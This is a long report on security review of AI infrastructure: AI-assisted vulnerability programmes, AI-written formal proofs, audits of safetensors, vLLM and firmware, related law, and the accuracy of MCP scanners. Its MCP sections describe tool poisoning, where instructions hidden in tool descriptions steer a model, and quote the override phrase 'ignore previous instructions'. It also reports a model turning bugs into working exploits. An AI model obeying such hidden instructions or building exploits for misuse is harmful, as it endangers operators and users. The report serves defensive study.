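Trail of Bits named 13 of the 19 projects, and none of them was made for AI. They include the download tool cURL, the Go programming language, the cryptography library pyca and the package registry PyPI. But AI components depend on some of them. For example, LiteLLM and vLLM both install aiohttp, a library for web requests. Its maintainers fixed eight privately reported flaws within hours. One flaw could make aiohttp use a person's login details to answer the wrong website.

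More than 30 projects had joined by the end of that week, and LiteLLM later announced that the programme had selected it as well. In that engagement, which has just ended, Trail of Bits reviewed the gateway's code, sorted its own findings and reports from independent researchers, and proposed patches. LiteLLM plans to release the fixes and advisories over three to four weeks, with fixes for the most severe flaws going first to a private registry. It has not yet published how many flaws there were or how serious they are.

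Those advisories may show what an AI-assisted review finds after specialists have already looked, because another firm, Veria Labs, had audited the same gateway in the spring. For that comparison to work, LiteLLM would have to separate Trail of Bits' discoveries from the outside reports, and flaws the audit could have caught from those in code written since.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic runs a larger programme, Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public (Anthropic, 2026). NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's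 traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, but Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes running totals for those scans. Its disclosure dashboard gives these figures for all Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
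|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows aren't strictly successive stages, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, without review by an outside firm. The firms have also confirmed thousands of findings that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic attributes this backlog to a lack of capacity.

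The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which is a very good rate for any kind of bug report. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers won't fix. Anthropic also sends the most serious findings for review first, so the rate may not hold for the roughly 28,000 that nobody has reviewed or reported.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the records in September for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The model had reported five flaws in cURL, and the maintainer accepted one as a vulnerability. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers usually know better whether an attacker can reach a piece of code, though they may also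 be tempted to play down flaws in their own work. Garrity also found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the detailed ledger listed 202. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates.

The number of patches is harder to inflate, and it is low. In May, 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported had been patched, about one in seven. Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the 90 days it normally gives maintainers before publishing. By November, the share was about one in eight, counting flaws of all severities. New reports keep arriving and some patches go unrecorded, so the true share among older reports is probably higher. Still, AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them.

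### Where the AI components are

None of the projects named on Anthropic's dashboard is an inference server or an agent framework. The closest are runc, which starts containers, and Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. The runc flaw let a malicious container image write to the host's files, so it matters to anyone who runs an inference server in a container. Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects, but the list is incomplete because it withholds a project's name until the disclosure period ends. NVIDIA may also have used the model on its GPU drivers, but Anthropic's updates don't mention any results.

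In the one good public example from an agent framework, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, reported in September 2026 that he had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe the Claude Agent SDK in formal mathematical languages. The work produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real. But Cherny had not presented them as security flaws, and some may have been harmless. TrendAI's survey of MCP servers also relied on AI analysis.

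The lack of examples partly reflects how the programmes choose projects, and doesn't mean that models are bad at reviewing AI components. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service that sends maintainers the model's reports without waiting for human review. The service accepts established projects of critical importance, and brand-new projects "do not typically qualify". It is also meant for teams that already keep up with serious reports. These criteria make sense for a scarce service, but they exclude a lone developer with a three-month-old MCP server, the sort of project that nobody else will review.

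The published flaws also differ from those typical of AI components. Most of the CVEs on the dashboard are memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, in programs written in C or similar languages. Injection and unsafe deserialization were more common in the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected. The models also find injection flaws, including a critical one in the publishing platform Ghost, but a good record on memory errors is only indirect evidence of how well a model would review an AI gateway.

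### Proofs for 123 libraries

Even a very good reviewer can miss a flaw that a formal proof would rule out, but few projects could afford such a proof. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal proofs, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

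The researchers began with tests that the libraries already had for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. A typical test passes some bytes to a library function and watches for a crash, so running it a billion times covers at most a billion inputs. The researchers turned the test into a mathematical statement that the program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement for the compiled program, and the core of Rocq, a long-established proof checker, verified each step.

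The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or more than 30 for each instruction. Nobody will read these proofs, but Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A bug report from the same model has no such check, so a person must investigate it.

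People have to read the statement and its assumptions. The proofs cover 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, under conditions that matter a great deal for AI components.

| What the proof covers | What it could miss in an AI component |
|---|---|
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | A missing login, or a pickle file that runs a command and lets the program exit normally |
| Functions that the existing test calls | Any function without a test |
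| Inputs under 64 MB | A model file of several gigabytes |
| A program with a single thread | Timing errors in a server that handles many requests at once |
| Code compiled for RISC-V processors | An error that a compiler introduces in the version for another processor |

RISC-V's simple instruction set is easier to describe mathematically, but most AI servers use x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that two security teams made, with the help of AI models, for a complete x86 program on Linux. The proof appears to be the first of its kind, so the lack of such proofs for x86 may not last long.

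A proof also depends on assumptions about the layers below the program. Anthropic and Theorem modelled Linux's behaviour and a fixed amount of memory mathematically, and the guarantee fails wherever a real machine behaves differently. AI agents had earlier written and verified lean-zip, a compression program, in the proof language Lean. The proof did not cover the Lean runtime, the software that runs the finished program, and a post on kirancodes.me describes a bug there.

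An operator should also check which version of a program a proof covers. Claude found hundreds of bugs while working on the proofs and prepared fixes. For the affected programs, the proof applies to the repaired code, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the old release. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a very widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

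For AI infrastructure, the best early targets are probably the small libraries that read untrusted files, such as image decoders and the safetensors loader. Their job is clear, and a memory error in one of them can give an attacker control of the whole server. In at least one case, Claude has proved more than that code won't crash, by showing that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format. Proving something useful about an AI gateway is harder because it has no such standard, so somebody must first write down exactly who may do what. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, think that choosing the right specification is now the bottleneck.

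### Swamped maintainers, attackers and who pays

Maintainers' main complaint is the volume of reports. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. A high- or critical-severity flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks to patch on average. Many of the AI-generated reports that maintainers receive are low quality, and even a correct report takes a small team time to handle.

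The programmes reply that they send better reports, and often patches too. Trail of Bits advises flooded maintainers to use AI tools that compare each new report with the open ones, which removes most of the noise, and to publish a threat model and severity rules so that researchers can discard weak findings before sending them. This is good advice, and aiohttp's eight quick fixes suggest that maintainers welcome well-prepared reports. But preparing such reports takes a lot of expert work. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to an initial group of about 30 projects, and there are thousands of MCP servers alone. If every report needs an expert's approval, most small components will still go unreviewed.

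Attackers can use the same models. An earlier Claude model turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic and OpenAI say they gave defenders access first. But Anthropic wrote in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It also expected many companies to have equally capable models soon, which would end the defenders' head start. Other people are already finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

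Attackers can use an AI model to look for flaws in an unreviewed MCP server whether or not its developer has done so. This is a reason to worry about the models, but a poor reason for defenders to avoid them. Developers have the advantage of being able to run the review before release, when a flaw endangers nobody and needs no coordinated disclosure. Operators can similarly scan the code they adopt, and Anthropic has committed to doing this for any open-source package it adopts in future.

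Another problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic have a financial interest in AI code review. OpenAI pays for the researchers in Patch the Planet, and Anthropic hires the firms that check Claude's findings. Both companies sell tools for scanning code and make components that need review. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. He also rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

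Anthropic has partly addressed this. It publishes a hash of the details of each finding it reports or plans to report, and once it releases the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. Maintainers can also judge whether a reported bug is real. But a hash can't reveal a finding that Anthropic left out, and neither check helps when the dispute is over what counts as a flaw. A person or model following Anthropic's policy on the MCP SDK would close OX Security's report without hiding anything. OX reached a different conclusion because it was free to use its own threat model.

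## The case for required independent audits

OpenAI's and Anthropic's review programmes are voluntary. Supporters of required audits expect voluntary review to stay rare, because a component's maker gains from releasing early while other people bear most of the losses from a flaw. If a gateway leaks its customers' provider keys, the customers pay for whatever the thieves use the keys to run. The maker loses some goodwill, but it might have lost those customers if it had delayed release by three months for an audit.

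In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich expect companies to spend too little on protecting data centres because they don't pay for the harm a breach can do to competitors and national security. They want governments to write a security standard for AI data centres, which agencies could then include in purchasing contracts. They concede that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, so underinvestment by private firms can't be the whole problem.

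The best evidence that makers neglect review comes from Korczynski and Korczynski of the security firm Ada Logics, who began examining 25 widely used open-source AI projects, including Ollama, Ray and LangChain, in late 2024. Sixteen had no security policy, so someone who found a flaw had no published way to report it. Nineteen ran no security scanner on their own code, and none consistently reviewed every proposed change. These gaps are easy to close, which suggests that nobody was pressing the maintainers to do so, though lack of time would also explain them, especially in projects that sell nothing.

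Thirteen of the projects had disclosed a CVE in the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski found no sign of earlier security work on the other twelve. A buyer who prefers components with no disclosed CVEs may therefore choose ones that nobody has examined. Published audits would help the buyer see which components have been examined.

Some makers pay for audits without a legal requirement. Trail of Bits lists September 2026 audits of OpenClaw and Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service for processing personal data. But a breach of either would make headlines, so their makers have more reason than most to pay for audits.

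### The safetensors audit

In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an audit of the safetensors library because they wanted it to be the default way to save models. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) published the full results for Trail of Bits in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, so outsiders can see what the audit found.

The report begins with its scope, naming the exact version of the code and listing the questions the client wanted answered. These included whether a malicious file could make the library run code and whether two programs could read the same file as two different models.

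Two consultants then worked from 20 to 24 March, for a total of two person-weeks. They ran tools that look for common coding mistakes and outdated dependencies, and read the library's code by hand. They also wrote tests that generated random models, saved and reloaded them, and checked that nothing had changed.

The auditors found ten problems, none of high severity. The most interesting was that the loader checked that the blocks of numbers followed one another without gaps but didn't check that the file ended after the last one. An attacker could add a second model in another format, so that one program would load the harmless model while another loaded the one with a backdoor. To show that a single file can be valid in two formats, the auditors made their PDF report a valid ZIP archive as well, with four examples inside.

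The loader could also miscalculate how much data to expect. It multiplied a block's dimensions together but kept only the last 64 bits of the result. If a file's header declared a block of 2³² by 2³² numbers, the true product would be 2⁶⁴, which needs 65 bits, so the loader would get zero. The file could contain no data for that block and still pass the check, and the program might then crash when it tried to use the block.

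Trail of Bits delivered a draft on 27 March. A month later it checked the repairs and counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. The table lists six of them.

| Problem | Severity | What Hugging Face did |
|---|---|---|
| Files could contain extra data at the end | Medium | The loader now rejects such files |
| Size calculations could overflow | Medium | The loader now checks for overflow |
| Few tests used hostile input | Medium | More tests and input checks |
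| Programs could disagree about repeated names in the header | Low | Better documentation |
| The script that converts old models unpickled them without restriction | Undetermined | A warning and a request for confirmation |
| The format allowed blocks of size zero | Informational | Withdrew its fix, because PyTorch produces such blocks |

A reader who sees only the total could easily misunderstand "resolved". Hugging Face documented the rule for repeated names, but other people's programs could still ignore it. The conversion script could still run an attacker's code after the user clicked through the warning. Both responses were reasonable, but an operator would need to know about them, and a certificate that listed only "nine of ten resolved" would leave them out.

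The auditors left the script's severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran it on its own servers and, if so, with what protection. In early 2024 HiddenLayer's *Silent Sabotage* described how an attacker could use a malicious model to take over Hugging Face's conversion service, then propose changes to other people's models in the service's name. Answering the auditors' question could have led them to this attack, but the service was outside the scope of their one-week audit of the library.

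EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* puts the result more strongly than the auditors did. The auditors, Dahlgren and colleagues, warn that they worked to a fixed time limit and that their findings should not be treated as complete. They found no way for a file to run code through the loader itself. Preventing that was the main reason for adopting the format, so the decision to make it the default was sound.

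A 2026 audit of vLLM by the security firm X41 D-Sec, managed by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges audits, had a more alarming result. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, vLLM's versions from 0.3.0 up to 0.22.0 could let people use the server without the operator's key. The flaw came from Starlette, a web library that vLLM depends on. Starlette rebuilt the address of each request partly from text that the sender controls, so security checks that relied on the rebuilt address could approve one address while the server answered another. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) credits the discovery to a senior expert reading the code by hand. An auditor who reviewed only vLLM's own code could have missed it.

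### Drivers, container tools and management controllers

Anyone can read the source code of safetensors or vLLM, so outsiders who distrust the maker can audit it themselves or hire an auditor. Much of the software underneath them is closed, and the argument for requiring audits is strongest there because outsiders often need the maker's permission to do one.

A GPU driver runs with kernel privileges and manages the GPU's memory. The Hacker News reports that an attack called GPUBreach used both kinds of access. A program with no special rights flipped bits in the GPU's memory until it corrupted the page tables, the records of which program may use which part of memory. The program could then read and change anything on the GPU. It then exploited memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the whole machine. A reviewer of a GPU driver should check that it doesn't trust values stored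 where the GPU can alter them.

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit needs administrator rights on the host because it has to prepare the GPU before a container starts. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the toolkit with a severity score of 9.0. The toolkit ran a helper program on the host that accepted settings from the container's image, so a malicious image could make the helper run the attacker's code outside the container with full rights. The toolkit is open source, which made outside review much easier.

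A server's management controller, which administrators use for remote restarts, can also change the server's start-up settings and install firmware, even when the server is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in controller firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. The researchers wrote working attacks for nine of them. One flaw was in the login code, which copied unchecked text into a fixed-size space, so an attacker could run code on the controller without a password. The firmware lacked protections that have been standard in other software for years. From the controller, the researchers also reached the server's operating system without any of its passwords and switched off the check that prevents a machine from starting unauthorised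 software.

NVIDIA's team had no source code, so it reconstructed how the firmware worked from a copy taken from a device, which few customers could afford to do. Researchers face the same obstacle when they study NVIDIA's own products. The company's recent GPUs can encrypt data in use so that even the cloud provider can't read it, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes this protection as hard to study because specifications are scarce and the design is proprietary. NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel modules since 2022, but the firmware on the GPU remains closed. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich think that AI chips are probably also poorly defended against side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secret keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. They blame closed designs for the lack of independent research.

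A maker might reasonably refuse to publish firmware that contains trade secrets. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can read the code without publishing it, but someone with influence over the maker has to request the audit.

### The S.A.F.E. programme

Large cloud companies have that influence. According to a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), many data-centre operators were already hiring outside experts to audit firmware. Each operator kept its results private, so a device maker might go through several similar audits, and smaller customers learned nothing from them. In 2023 Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project, a non-profit that develops shared data-centre hardware designs, to set up a common process called the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme.

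Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), a device maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list. The first three were Atredis, IOActive and NCC Group, which also helped design the programme. A technical committee approves reviewers and gives most weight to their sample reports. New reviewers get a one-year trial. The committee can remove a reviewer for poor work, such as endorsing firmware with a password written into its code. A reviewer can't be controlled by a company it audits or have links to a firm that sells vulnerabilities.

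The review starts with a threat model and can cover three levels of attack. At the first, reviewers read the firmware's source code for flaws such as leftover debugging access or a way around the start-up checks. At the second, they examine the boundaries between parts of a device. The third covers physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply so that it skips a check. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) gives an example of each of the last two from work at NCC Group. In one device, the boundary between the main system and a new secure area was so unclear that an attacker could use one to attack the other. In another, reviewers quickly showed that physical interference could plausibly defeat the start-up checks.

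The maker receives a full report, which normally stays confidential, and the reviewer checks the repairs. The public gets a short signed report with the scope, a hash of the exact firmware and a list of vulnerabilities with their severity scores. Many servers can report the hash of the firmware they are running, so an operator can check automatically whether it matches the reviewed version. Intel planned a live demonstration of this for October 2023.

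Bryankel calls the short reports "unredacted", but the programme's rules let a maker withhold findings that need a long time to fix, normally for up to 90 days. The maker also decides whether to publish the report. A report that lists no flaws is therefore good evidence of the review's scope and the version reviewed, but weaker evidence of what the reviewers found. It's fair to give makers time to fix flaws, but a public note that findings had been withheld would warn buyers without helping attackers much.

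AMD was one of the first companies to take part, with a trial report on its Instinct MI300X, a data-centre GPU. AMD's bug bounty still excluded Instinct GPUs in spring 2026, so the MI300X had a contracted review before AMD openly invited outsiders to examine it. The memory maker SK hynix published a report on a solid-state drive. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI GPUs, was not among the device makers that Bryankel named.

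AMI completed reviews of its open-source editions of start-up and management-controller firmware in 2024. NVIDIA found 18 flaws in AMI's firmware, but its article doesn't identify the edition. A buyer shouldn't assume that a review of one edition covers the others, and can use the hash to check which one was reviewed.

The most open example is Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that verifies the rest at startup. NCC Group published both its full audit of Caliptra and the short report. Publishing a full audit is easier for an open design because it has no secrets to protect.

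IOActive (2026) reports growing interest in S.A.F.E. from device makers, though the company earns money from the reviews. The programme supports the claim that powerful buyers can obtain reviews that makers wouldn't otherwise publish. But the buyers behind it were Microsoft and Google. A ten-person company that rents one GPU can't demand such reviews, so it would need a law that requires them.

### What the law requires in December 2026

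Few of the current rules require anyone independent to examine an AI component.

| Rule | State in December 2026 | Who checks security |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply, and most others start on 11 December 2027 | Usually the maker, who signs a declaration |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed until December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the maker, who signs a declaration |
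| UK code of practice and ETSI standard | Published, but voluntary | The developer and operator, preferably with independent testers |
| US federal software purchasing | Each agency sets its own policy | The agency, which may accept the maker's declaration |
| FedRAMP, for cloud services sold to US agencies | Applies | An independent assessor |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the most important law for components because it covers nearly all software and hardware sold in the EU, whether or not it involves AI. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they must also assess a product's risks, ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and keep a bill of materials. They must regularly test and review the product's security and fix flaws throughout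 a support period, which is normally at least five years. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act requires a security review, but the maker can usually do it alone. Some product categories, including hypervisors and container runtimes, normally require outside assessment. Inference servers, AI gateways and MCP servers have no category of their own, so most of their makers will be able to assess their own products. This seems odd for gateways, which hold so many keys, but lawmakers settled the list of categories before gateways were widely known.

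Open-source projects face lighter requirements under the act. Someone who publishes free software without making a business of it has no duties. A foundation that supports software for commercial use counts as a "steward", which must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited flaws, but can't be fined. The Linux Foundation, whose PyTorch Foundation hosts vLLM, will probably be a steward. A company that builds vLLM into a product for sale must meet the full requirements and take care that the parts it uses don't weaken the product. If it finds a flaw in vLLM, it must tell the maintainers. An open-source product on the list can also avoid outside assessment if its maker publishes the technical documentation.

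A company that sells software in the EU will find it hard to call its default secure if the software accepts commands from anyone until the customer turns on a login. Anyscale has replied that security belongs outside the cluster, and in the EU it could have to persuade a regulator of this as well as its users.

The EU AI Act covers fewer products but refers directly to attacks on AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including through poisoned training data and altered models. For most of these systems, the provider assesses compliance itself and signs the declaration. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already required outside assessment. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these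 duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The AI Act also requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information the provider needs. But publishers of free and open-source components are exempt, so a bank that uses vLLM to score loans can't use this rule to get an audit report from vLLM's maintainers.

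The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard EN 304 223 on the code. The code's 13 principles cover topics such as threat modelling and the supply chain. Under the code, developers "shall" test their systems for security before release and "should" use independent testers, which means that independent testing is only recommended. Neither provision is legally binding, but a customer can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

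American federal agencies no longer follow a single rule when they buy software. Under a policy that followed a 2021 presidential order, agencies had to get a signed form in which software makers stated that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that policy in January 2026, in memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, and it may still ask for a bill of materials or the form, which is only the maker's own declaration. The new policy lets agencies demand an audit but doesn't require them to ask for anything. In the defense act for 2026, Congress also told the Department of Defense to develop security requirements for the AI systems it buys.

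FedRAMP comes closest to what supporters of required audits want. It generally requires a company that sells a cloud service to federal agencies to get an independent assessment of the service's security. But the assessors examine the service as a whole. They might test whether outsiders can break in, but not read the source code of the inference server inside.

### Stale reports, paperwork and volunteers

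An audit covers one version, and many AI components change every few weeks. The public record of vLLM's unsafe pickle messages lists 29 affected versions. Auditing each for two person-weeks, the time spent on safetensors, would have taken 58 person-weeks, and vLLM is a far larger program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that in July 2026 researchers disclosed three high-severity flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Korczynski and Korczynski had included Diffusers among their 25 projects less than two years earlier. They could have missed the flaws, since their review allowed only four hours for reading each project's code, or the developers could have added them later.

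The usual proposal for handling new releases is to review the changes. Under S.A.F.E., a maker gives the reviewer the differences between the new firmware and the last approved version, and the reviewer updates the threat model and examines what is new. This works well for firmware, which has relatively few releases. For an inference server, a rule could require a new review only when the code for login, file loading or network messages changes. A small change elsewhere can still undo a protection, but the rule would cover the areas where AI components have repeatedly had serious flaws.

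Critics also expect required audits to turn into paperwork. A maker who needs a certificate has reason to choose the cheapest acceptable auditor and the narrowest scope. The designers of S.A.F.E. tried to avoid this by not setting a pass mark. Kondziela and colleagues contrast S.A.F.E. with certifications that check a list of fixed requirements. Reviewers can also refuse to issue a short report if the maker hasn't given them enough information.

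Buyers who aren't specialists can't tell from a list of findings whether a product is good enough. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D., a set of specific security requirements for each kind of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* supports the addition because S.A.F.E. had never specified what makers should build. Fixed requirements are useful for basics, such as whether firmware has the memory protections that AMI's lacked. They can't replace an expert who asks an unexpected question, as X41's did about Starlette. A law that required audits could demand both fixed requirements and expert review. It could also require makers to publish the scope of each audit and the number of reviewer days, so that buyers could recognise a token effort.

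The burden on volunteers is the hardest objection to answer. In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, OSTIF's founder, Derek, offered the project help and stressed that the audit would be free and that OSTIF's past work hadn't demanded much of maintainers. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, paid for the audit. But the most serious flaw was in Starlette, whose maintainer hadn't asked for an audit of vLLM. The maintainer had to prepare a fix while many affected projects got in touch and unrelated security reports kept arriving. OSTIF says that the maintainer "owed us nothing" and could have left thousands of projects to protect themselves.

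Supporters of the Cyber Resilience Act can reply that it puts the legal duty on companies that sell products, not on unpaid authors. The duty belongs with those companies, but placing it there doesn't reduce the number of reports maintainers receive. A company that audits its product will send whatever it finds to the same few maintainers, and more companies will be auditing. The act requires a company that fixes a component to share the fix with the maintainer, which should help, but the maintainer still has to check that it doesn't break anyone else's software.

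Buyers could pay for the repair as well as the audit. In the Starlette case, Alpha-Omega paid for the search and Amazon Web Services helped pay to warn the affected projects, but OSTIF asked its readers to donate to the person who wrote the fix.

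## Whether reviews find the flaws that matter

Every kind of review in the last few sections depends on the reviewer telling real flaws from harmless code. A reviewer can flag harmless code (a false positive) or miss a real flaw (a false negative). *RealVuln* (2026), a test set for code scanners, includes 120 examples of safe code that looks vulnerable. In one, a login function passes a user's text to a database library. This looks like database injection, but the library keeps the text separate from the command, so the function is safe.

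Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that raise an alarm. If a program contains 40 flaws and a reviewer raises ten alarms, eight of them real, the precision is 80% and the recall is 20%. Low precision wastes maintainers' time, and low recall leaves users exposed. Precision is much easier to measure because you only have to check the alarms, whereas to measure recall you need to know about the flaws the reviewer missed.

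### 27 alarms on 33 servers

For *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026), who runs a website that compares security tools, ran a small test of Cisco's mcp-scanner on 33 MCP servers in April 2026. The servers offered AI models a total of 433 tools. The scanner compares each tool's description with word patterns associated with attacks. It raised 27 alarms, and a person checked every one.

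| What Cankurt found | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions about which tool to call first | 8 |
| Tools doing what they advertise, such as taking screenshots | 10 |
| Other false alarms | 3 |
| Real concerns | 6 |

Six of the 27 alarms were correct, a precision of 22%. All eight alarms for prompt injection came from routine phrases like "You MUST call this function first". Another alarm, for script injection, concerned a tool whose description mentioned scripts only because the tool removes them.

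Even this small count involved some difficult judgements. Cankurt dismissed ten alarms because the tools were doing what their makers intended, but counted a database tool that runs any SQL command as a real concern, though its makers intended that too. The article lists one alarm about the same database server as both false and real. If it was false, precision falls to 19%. Recall is unknown because Cankurt did not review the tools that raised no alarms.

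Cankurt also ran mcp-scan, which checks whether a server's tool descriptions change between two requests. It flagged all 33 servers for this, so the check couldn't help anyone choose between them, and every case looked harmless.

### Pattern scanners on thousands of servers

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, found much the same problem on a far larger scale. They collected 64,611 different MCP servers and used AI agents to install them and to diagnose and repair failures. More than 37,000 servers ran well enough for live testing, which the researchers confirmed by exchanging real messages with them. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, so a user learns very little from the warning. Different scanners gave inconsistent results, and when people checked a sample of the alarms, fewer than half were true. That doesn't mean half the servers are safe, because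 one server can set off several alarms.

Precision also varies greatly between types of flaw. In September 2026, Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP Registry for text patterns, then checked 42 alarms of each type by hand (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026).

| Type of flaw | Real, out of 42 alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 93% |
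| Passing a caller's credentials to another service | 33 | 79% |
| Open to the network without protection | 30 | 71% |
| Fetching addresses without checking them | 30 | 71% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 16 | 38% |
| Permissions that are too broad | 10 | 24% |
| Command injection | 7 | 17% |

The scanner was most reliable on missing version numbers, which Kraishan rates as low in severity, and least reliable on command injection, which Kraishan rates as high. A missing version number is visible on a single line, so a text pattern can find it. Command injection is harder to recognise because a reviewer has to follow a piece of text through the program and see whether an outsider controls it by the time it reaches a system command, which a text pattern can't do.

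Overall, 56% of the checked alarms were real. That figure weights each type of alarm equally, though alarms about open servers were far more common than the rest. Weighting each type by the number of servers it affected raises the share of real alarms to about 68%.

The scanner's recall may be much lower than it looks. Kraishan also read 120 files that had raised no alarm and found real flaws in two of them, or 1.7%. If those 120 were typical of the unflagged files among the almost 249,000 scanned, the scanner missed flaws in roughly 4,000 files. It caught about 3,200 real flaws among its 4,719 alarms, so its recall would be around 44%. Because this estimate rests on only two misses, the data are consistent with a recall anywhere from about 18% to 72%. Kraishan makes no estimate for the whole registry, which is sensible given so few misses.

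The survey also gives some of the figures missing from TrendAI's comparison of popular and obscure servers. In the most popular tenth of servers, 7.5% had a high-severity alarm, compared with 18.6% in the second-least popular tenth. The rate showed no clear trend across the tenths in between. The most popular servers therefore seem somewhat safer, but users can infer almost nothing from a moderate number of stars.

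### The search for tool poisoning

An MCP server describes its tools to the AI model in ordinary language. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model in those descriptions. This is one of the most discussed attacks on MCP, but scans of published servers have found almost no sign of it.

In March 2026 the independent researcher Christopher Lusk scanned 1,139 servers with the WAINGRO scanner. *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It* (Lusk, 2026) reports seven alarms for hidden instructions, none of them a confirmed attack. Two came from security tools that contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions" because they search for it. Another came from a file written to test a defence. Kraishan's larger scan found no tool poisoning either.

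Ordinary flaws were common in Lusk's scan, which flagged 53% of servers for having no authentication, 16% for accessing credentials and 9% for signs of unsafe file paths. These are unchecked pattern matches, and Lusk accepts that some of the credential access is legitimate. Kraishan flagged only 9.6% of servers for being open to the network. That figure is lower partly because Kraishan's patterns looked for specific lines that open a server up, such as a setting that turns authentication off, whereas Lusk counted servers with no login mechanism.

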